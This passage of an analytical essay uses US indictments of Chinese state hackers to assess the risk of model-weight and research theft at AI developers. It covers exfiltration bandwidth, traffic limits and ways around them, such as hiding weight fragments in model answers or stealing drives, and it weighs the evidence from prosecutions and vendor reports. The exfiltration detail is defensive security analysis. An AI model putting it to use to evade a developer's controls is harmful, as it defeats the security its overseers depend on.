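The Guangdong indictment suggests how much data contractors are used to moving. In it, the U.S. Department of Justice lists the approximate quantity stolen from 21 of the 25 numbered victims. The median victim lost 76 gigabytes, and several lost 2 gigabytes or less. Together, the 21 lost about 3.6 terabytes between late 2014 and early 2020, slightly more than one copy of a model the size of GLM-5.5.

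The largest theft, however, was the 1.2 terabytes from the mechanical engineering company. The hackers were active there in April and May 2018 and again in March 2020. Taking all of it in two months would have required an average of only about 1.8 megabits per second, less than streaming a high-definition film does.

They didn't hide the data especially well, either. They usually packed stolen documents into compressed, encrypted files and often renamed them to look like pictures. In March 2020 Li looked through 40 of these files in an image folder on the Spanish defence firm's webmail server. If they contained all 900 gigabytes that the firm lost, they averaged more than 22 gigabytes each, and anyone who searched the server for unusually large images would have found them.

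The table shows how long different thefts would take at three speeds. The first is a fast office connection, the second is the average speed of the 1.2-terabyte theft, and the third is a strict limit chosen for illustration rather than taken from any developer's published settings.

| What the thief copies | Size | 1,000 megabits per second | 1.8 megabits per second | 0.1 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
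| Weights with 3 trillion parameters | 3 terabytes | 7 hours | 5 months | 7.6 years |
| Weights with 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2 hours | 7 weeks | 2.5 years |
| The median Guangdong theft | 76 gigabytes | 10 minutes | 4 days | 10 weeks |
| A Massachusetts drug company's chemistry and test results | 2 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 2.5 hours | 2 days |
| A long research document | 5 megabytes | Under a second | 22 seconds | 7 minutes |

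A model's size alone is not much of a barrier to theft. An intruder with a fast, unmonitored connection could copy a very large model overnight. With a strict limit on outgoing data, the same theft would take years, which is longer than the model is likely to stay valuable and would give defenders time to notice. With a limit ten times looser, stealing 1 terabyte would still take about three months.

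### Ways around the limit

A limit like this works only if it covers all outgoing data, including the model's answers to the public. At 0.1 megabits per second, a developer could send its customers about 12,500 characters, or some 2,000 words, each second, and a popular service sends far more than that. An intruder who controlled the computers that run the model might hide pieces of the weights among its answers, and the traffic would look normal.

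The October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that checks whether answers really come from a particular set of weights. Answers with data hidden in them would presumably fail the check. The company also now attaches a digital signature to all the text its models produce and pass around internally. So far the signatures have caught one rare and harmless fault.

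Developers also have to move weights themselves, from the data centre where they trained a model to those where customers use it. Those transfers need fast connections, which an intruder might try to use. Someone could also steal the weights physically, since 3 terabytes fits on an ordinary portable drive. In October, Anthropic added physical security to its goals because it is building more data centres of its own.

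Limits on outgoing data are nearly useless for protecting research secrets. Even at the slowest speed in the table, an attacker could have taken the drug company's 2 gigabytes in two days, and could take a description of a new training method in minutes. Staff must also be able to send email, so a developer can't apply the strictest limit to the computers where people discuss their research.

The same applies to unpublished findings about encryption. In early December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. Such a discovery might fit in a few pages, so a developer would have to protect it mainly by limiting who can read it and monitoring what they do with it.

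### What stronger defence would cost

Rosen argues that the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information to defend themselves against states. Mehta notes that all of this could slow the development of new models.

Isolation is probably the most disruptive measure. Researchers on a network with no internet connection can't simply download open-source software or send a result to a colleague elsewhere, because somebody has to check whatever goes in or out. A company also can't fully isolate a model it sells, because customers need to reach it online at any hour.

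Anthropic has been trying to find out how much productivity it would lose by working on isolated networks. In May 2026 it was sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main working environments under extreme security rules. It spent most of the effort on measuring lost productivity and put off the physical security that such a system would also need. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, but the October update includes no figure for the lost productivity.

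Anthropic's broadest security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In the same roadmap, the company says it is plausible that as soon as early 2027 its AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that develop AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. But if both dates hold, Anthropic could have the model most worth stealing several months before it finishes the improvements meant to protect it.

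Some measures are less burdensome than isolation. RAND points out that most people who work with a model don't need to be able to copy its weights. They need to send it questions, run tests or train it further, all of which they can do through an interface that doesn't give them access to the file. A developer could therefore greatly reduce the number of people who can copy a model without stopping many of them from using it.

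Protecting research secrets this way would be much harder, because researchers have to read them to do their jobs. If one team can't see another's failed experiments, it may repeat them. A developer that restricted its methods as tightly as its weights would lose some of the open discussion that helped it find those methods.

Competition makes developers less willing to accept these burdens, because a company that slows its research for security may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the roadmap of its own goals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the recommendations have included RAND's level 4 since an earlier version of the policy, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. So Anthropic thinks everyone should meet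 a standard that it doesn't yet meet and hasn't promised to reach alone. That position is convenient for the company, but it also addresses the problem of competition, since a rule for all developers would remove much of the disadvantage of going first.

### The case for government help

Neuberger thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would put similar costs on every American developer, though not on Chinese ones. It could also make thefts harder to keep quiet. Anthropic's (2026) proposals for legislation count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the company as a "critical safety incident", a category that some state laws already require developers to report.

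Rosen wants the government to give developers classified assessments of the threat and access to specialists. Companies can hire some of this expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from American intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state espionage, told the Financial Times that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Former officers know how a service like the MSS works, but once they leave government they no longer see its latest intelligence on what a particular bureau is planning. A warning also helps only if the company gives it to someone trustworthy. The engine maker gave its warning to the wrong person when it asked Gu to look into the web address that American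 investigators had flagged.

Government help has drawbacks for developers. The agencies that know most about foreign hackers often hack foreign networks themselves, and might take a close interest in models that find software flaws. Stricter vetting could also make it harder to employ foreign researchers, on whom American AI companies depend heavily.

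## How far can the record be trusted as a guide?

The record is good evidence of how the bureaus' hackers broke into particular victims. It is weaker evidence of what the MSS most wants, because US officials chose which cases to make public. It also hardly covers frontier AI developers since 2023. A developer could mistake a long list of victims for proof of interest in AI, or the lack of a public case for proof that it is safe.

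### Which cases prosecutors bring

Prosecutors can charge a hacker only if they have evidence they are willing to show in court. Hinck and Maurer (2020), in *Persistent Enforcement*, point out that this excludes some cases. Courts often can't admit what intelligence agencies collect, and using it could reveal how the agencies got it. Prosecutors also have to name individuals in an indictment, whereas the FBI could blame North Korea in 2014 for hacking Sony Pictures without naming anyone.

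Prosecutors don't charge everyone they know was involved. In the Hubei case, the Justice Department charged seven people but wrote that it had identified dozens of officers, hackers and support staff. The public copy of the indictment also omits some details about victims, such as where the steel company is based.

Some cases depend on a victim's help. The FBI caught Xu Yanjun, the Jiangsu officer, because an engineer at GE Aviation agreed to cooperate after agents asked him about a talk he had given in China. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, agents then wrote to Xu in the engineer's name, and GE let them send him a two-page company document. A company that never notices an intrusion can't give this kind of help, and one that does notice may withhold it to avoid publicity.

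The record probably also leaves out the most careful hackers. The Guangdong pair weren't especially careful, yet they had been hacking for more than ten years when prosecutors charged them. Even then, according to *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference*, security companies weren't tracking them as an organised threat. FBI agents in Spokane helped lead the investigation, and Hanford, the nuclear site that Li failed to break into in 2018, is in the same federal court district as Spokane. The pair may therefore have come to the FBI's attention through a failed attack on a government target, and they might have gone undetected for longer if they had left government sites alone.

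Hinck and Maurer suggest that charges might also lead other state-backed hackers to tighten their own security after seeing colleagues named in public. If so, the methods in an old indictment would be a poor guide to what a bureau's better hackers do now.

All this makes it risky to draw conclusions from the number of cases. In 2019 John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said that 90 percent of the economic espionage cases it had charged in eight years involved China, "which means the rest of the world isn't doing it" (FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019)). The figure covers only cases that his own department had found, investigated and decided to charge. China may well be responsible for most economic espionage, but a department that looked hardest at China would produce a high figure either way. Similarly, the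 shortage of AI companies among the known victims doesn't show how often hackers attack them.

Prosecutions are a small sample of hacking. Third Way's *To Catch a Hacker* estimates that fewer than 1 percent of computer crimes reported in the United States lead to an arrest, whereas police clear about 18 percent of property crimes and 46 percent of violent ones. The estimate covers all computer crime, and the FBI presumably puts more effort into state hackers than into ordinary fraud.

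### What security companies publish

Apart from court records, much of what the public knows about state hacking comes from companies that sell protection against it. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, tested whether commercial interests affect what these companies publish. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres.

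Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13 percent, discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and just 22 made them the main subject. One company found that 36 percent of the targets in an email campaign by APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, belonged to civil society. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, so anyone who relied on them would have thought that the group had little interest in activists.

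The paper's explanation is that public reports are mainly advertising. A company gives away some of its findings to attract customers for its private reports and protection services, so it prefers to publish on unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble its customers. When commercial reports on civil society named a country as the attacker, it was China, Russia or Iran in 88 percent of cases. Independent research centres attributed more attacks to other governments than to those three. By the paper's own account, these centres are also biased, because they concentrate on civil society.

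Unlike the victims these companies neglected, an AI developer is rich and famous, and it buys security products. A vendor that caught Chinese hackers inside an AI developer would have a strong commercial reason to publish the story, if its customer allowed it. When vendors report no attacks, that is therefore slightly better evidence that none happened if the target is an AI developer than if it is an activist. But vendors' reports may exaggerate how often hackers attack AI companies compared with less prominent targets. Even for a potential customer, these reports are not enough on their own. Maschmeyer told the news site Cybersecurity Dive that "a significant chunk of activity that may threaten your organization is missing".

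Indictments don't have quite the same bias, since dissidents and religious figures feature heavily in several of them. So a vendor's report and an indictment that agree about what a group wants are more convincing than two vendors' reports that agree, provided the prosecutors didn't get the idea from the vendor.

### What the courts have tested

None of the nine cases compared earlier seems to have reached a verdict. Hinck and Maurer counted 24 sets of public US charges since 2014, against 93 people in total, over hacking or online influence campaigns that the two researchers thought a foreign state was behind. Seven of the 24 sets were against Chinese hackers. Only 6 percent of the 93 people had been arrested by 2020.

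Xu Yanjun's trial is the main exception, but people sometimes overstate what it settled. The jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage and to steal trade secrets, and of attempting both against GE. FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), however, describes him as a Chinese intelligence officer convicted after extradition "on hacking charges".

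Prosecutors did show the jury evidence that Xu had recruited insiders at the French engine maker and had one of them plant malware on a colleague's computer. On appeal, Xu argued that some jurors might have convicted him of conspiracy because of the French hacking and others because of GE. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit answered that this didn't matter, because jurors had to agree that he joined a conspiracy but not on which acts advanced it. The verdict therefore shows that all 12 jurors were sure an MSS officer had conspired to steal aviation secrets, but not that they all accepted the prosecutors' account of the malware, although Xu's lawyers at least had the chance to challenge it.

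Xu served about a third of his 20-year sentence. Biden (2024), in *Executive Grant of Clemency*, reduced it to time served, on condition that he leave the United States and not return. Xu also had to give up any further challenge to his conviction, so no other court is likely to re-examine the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that his release was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China.

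Ji Chaoqun returned to China in the same exchange. A Chicago jury had convicted him in 2022 of working for the MSS under Xu's direction. Ji collected background information on people the ministry might recruit and later joined the US Army. His case is further evidence that Xu ran agents in the United States, but it didn't involve hacking.

The next test could be the trial of Xu Zewei, the contractor in the Shanghai case. The Justice Department has charged him with nine counts of wire fraud, computer intrusion, identity theft and related conspiracies. None of these crimes depends on who gave the orders, so a jury could convict him without deciding whether the Shanghai bureau directed him, though prosecutors will presumably try to prove that it did. Xu maintains that the Italian police arrested the wrong man, and an acquittal on that ground wouldn't clear the bureau.

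China denies involvement. Cluley reports that its foreign ministry opposed Xu Zewei's extradition and claimed that cases against Chinese citizens are fabrications. In 2015 China promised the United States not to carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage, so an admission would mean that it had broken that promise. The foreign ministry would probably deny the charges whether or not they were true, so its denial is weak evidence. The denial would carry more weight if the ministry answered specific allegations, for example by explaining what Xu's employer, Shanghai Powerock, did.

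US officials have been just as general at times. When the Justice Department charged the Tianjin hackers, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein reminded listeners that the two defendants were innocent until proven guilty. A few minutes later he said, "America and many allies know what China is doing" (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). He may have had intelligence that justified the second statement, but a court can't test it without seeing it.

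### How long charges take

The Tianjin charges of 2018 cover hacking that began in 2006, and the Hubei charges of 2024 cover hacking that began in 2010. Across the nine cases, the median gap between the first year of hacking and the public charges is ten years, and the shortest is five, in the Shanghai case. If hackers started hacking AI developers in 2023 and prosecutors worked at the same pace, the first charges would appear in 2028 at the earliest, and more likely around 2033.

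That projection is too pessimistic about single break-ins, because hackers who stay active for years make the gap between a break-in and its disclosure look longer. The Guangdong indictment covers the attack on the British AI firm, which had happened only three months earlier. A break-in can become public quickly if the FBI is already close to charging the people responsible, but a new group attacking AI developers might not be under investigation yet.

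The projection could also be too optimistic because it uses only cases that are already public. For cases still under investigation or under seal, the gap will end up longer than it is now. Some operations will never lead to charges.

Warnings from agencies and companies can come sooner, but not always by much. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) compares how long several networks of hijacked devices, which Chinese hackers used to hide the source of their traffic, ran before US authorities disrupted them. One lasted nearly two years and another more than four. QTFY, the Nanjing group that authorities exposed in August 2026, had worked for the Chinese state since at least 2018. Lumen, an American network company, tracked QTFY's systems for a year before publishing a description of them. An AI developer that searched only public warnings in 2025 would have found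 nothing about QTFY, even though at least one company was already watching it.

### How "China-nexus" becomes a bureau

Attribution sometimes becomes more precise because investigators find new evidence. When Microsoft disclosed the Exchange break-ins in March 2021, it blamed state-sponsored hackers operating out of China. In July 2021 the United States and its partners named the MSS. By July 2025, more than four years after Microsoft's disclosure, prosecutors had named the MSS's Shanghai bureau, a company and two men, and had described reports that one of the men sent to a bureau officer about his intrusions.

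A claim can become more precise as it is retold, without any new evidence. Suppose a security company reports that a China-nexus group attacked an AI developer. A journalist writes that Chinese state hackers did it, a policy paper attributes it to the MSS because the MSS does most of the hacking in recent indictments, and a speaker then suggests the Shanghai bureau because of its interest in American research. Each addition is plausible, but the only evidence is still the security company's report, which doesn't identify an agency.

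Coverage of QTFY shows how easily hacking could be wrongly attributed to the MSS. Cybersecurity Dive called its members "China-nexus hackers" and a state-backed group. Both descriptions are accurate, but the group worked for a private company that served the army as well as the MSS. A reader who took either description to mean the MSS would be blaming the ministry for break-ins that the army may have ordered.

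Official summaries can also blur which hacking was done for the MSS. In the March 2025 announcement reproduced by Flashpoint, the Justice Department wrote that freelancers and i-Soon employees hacked at the direction of the MSS and the police ministry. That sentence also covers the APT27 members Yin and Zhou, but their indictment doesn't mention the MSS. A reader who saw only the announcement could reasonably, but wrongly, count their victims among the MSS's.

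The Shanghai case has also changed in retelling. Greig refers to Xu Zewei as a "Chinese official", though prosecutors describe him as an employee of a company that hacked for the government. FDD writes that the Exchange campaign probably gave the MSS access to the files of "tens of thousands" of American organisations, but according to the FBI, the hackers targeted more than 60,000 and got into about 12,700. These slips matter for an AI developer because an official's targets are much better evidence of what the ministry wants than a contractor's, and because counting attempts as break-ins exaggerates the hackers' success.

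When people repeat a claim, they usually drop the degree of confidence first. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, which lists 30 campaigns that the US government has attributed to states, also covers how confident the government was in its attributions. Anyone who quotes a claim about an AI developer should likewise state how confident the source was, and use the name that the original investigators used.

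### Do state hackers look for weights?

No public indictment, government advisory or company incident report seems to describe state hackers searching for model weights, though one may exist. People often say that state hackers are now after weights in particular, but the best-known sources they cite support a weaker claim.

In the reports described earlier, CrowdStrike, Google and Proofpoint referred to AI capabilities, AI research and non-public information, but did not specifically mention weights. RAND studied how attackers could steal weights, rather than what Chinese hackers had been caught doing.

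The prediction that the ministry will target model weights is sensible, but each step in the usual argument for it is an inference. The argument is that China's wish for self-reliance gives it an interest in AI, and that this interest will lead it to weights because they are the most valuable thing a developer has. An account of hackers searching a developer's network for weight files would be far better evidence, even if they had failed to copy them.

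### Who benefits from saying what

Security companies would eventually lose customers if they regularly invented attacks, but they gain from describing the threat as serious and their analysts as skilled. A guess about China's motives, such as CrowdStrike's, helps them do both.

AI developers' interests are more mixed. Hinck and Maurer note that companies often find it useful to blame a foreign state for a breach, since people then ask how the government can protect them rather than why their security failed. A developer that wants stricter limits on Chinese access to chips would also benefit from publicizing Chinese theft. But if it admitted that its weights had been stolen, customers and investors might lose confidence in it, and regulators might demand more of it. It could much more easily announce a failed attack, as OpenAI did with the 2024 phishing emails. Developers' own disclosures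 are therefore likely to overrepresent failed attacks relative to successful thefts.

The US government uses charges partly to put pressure on China. Rosenstein called exposure through the courts "a valuable tool", and Hinck and Maurer think the 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers helped bring about China's promise the following year. The Justice Department decides for itself whether to charge someone, but a few officials from the White House and other departments may discuss when to announce the charges. A case that becomes public during a dispute over AI chips might have been ready for months. The government may also stay silent, for example while investigators are still watching the hackers or a diplomat is negotiating a prisoner exchange.

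None of these interests is a reason to ignore a source. The most useful evidence is either a statement that goes against the source's own interest, such as Anthropic's admission that its defences don't cover the best state hackers, or a detail that an outsider can check.

### Mistaking a long victim list for an interest in AI

The targets in the Guangdong case are weak evidence that the hackers were following "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan. When officials announced the charges, Demers said the hackers had targeted eight of the plan's ten sectors, and he called the plan "as much a roadmap to theft as it is guidance to innovate". But the sectors are as broad as new materials, biotechnology and next-generation information technology, so two hackers with hundreds of victims in rich countries would hit most of them even without the plan. The two also started hacking in 2009, six years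 before China published it.

Suppose that one in every hundred companies that hackers might attack works mainly on AI, and that a group picks 300 victims without considering AI. On average, three of them will be AI companies, and there is a 95 percent chance of at least one. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but it shows why one machine-learning laboratory on the Hubei group's list, or one AI firm among the Guangdong pair's victims, is poor evidence that the hackers were targeting AI. Ten AI companies among 20 victims would be stronger evidence, as would a short list of researchers at a single developer.

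Indiscriminate hacking is still dangerous for an AI developer, since a contractor who gets in by chance can copy the same files as one who was ordered to break in. But such a break-in isn't a reason to expect that a bureau's best hackers will follow.

### Mistaking silence for safety

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a theft was in the first place and how likely the public was to hear about one. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that someone had stolen a frontier developer's weights by now, and a 30 percent chance that any theft would have become public. In 100 such situations, there would be 20 thefts, six of them public. If no theft is public, the real situation is one of the other 94, and 14 of those include a secret theft. In this example, the chance of a theft has fallen only from 20 percent to about 15 percent.

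If 80 percent of thefts became public, only four of the 20 would remain secret. Those four would be among 84 situations with no public report of a theft, so the chance of a theft despite the silence would be about 5 percent. The table gives the result for other starting points.

| Chance of a theft before considering the silence | If 10% of thefts become public | If 30% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
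| 5% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1% |
| 20% | 18% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 41% | 17% |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk, but they show what people have to believe to find the silence very reassuring. Someone who puts the chance of a theft at 50 percent before considering the silence, and below 20 percent afterward, must think that the public would have learned of more than three in four thefts.

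That seems high, because a theft is public by now only if the developer or somebody else noticed it, disclosed it, and did so soon enough. If the chances of these three conditions were 60, 70 and 70 percent, the public would hear of about 29 percent of thefts. Better monitoring of outgoing data could raise the first figure, and new reporting laws could raise the second.

Bulk theft of research secrets is easier to notice, but the theft of a few documents or one mailbox may leave no obvious trace. If a developer noticed only a fifth of such small thefts, and half of those eventually became public, again with a 70 percent chance that they had done so by now, the public would know of 7 percent. The absence of a public report would then lower a 20 percent chance of theft only to 19 percent.

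The public would also be less likely to learn that the MSS was behind a theft than to learn of the theft itself. A developer might announce a break-in without knowing who did it, or a security company might link the thieves to China without naming the ministry. If the public learned of 30 percent of MSS thefts, but investigators named the ministry in only a third of those, the absence of a known MSS case would reduce a 20 percent chance that an MSS theft had occurred to about 18 percent.

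The lack of any public report of stolen weights will become stronger evidence that no theft occurred as time passes, but only slowly. Suppose the chance of noticing a theft stayed at 60 percent and the chance of disclosing it at 70 percent. Even if enough time had passed to rule out delay as the reason for the silence, the chance that someone had stolen weights by 2026 would still be about 13 percent.
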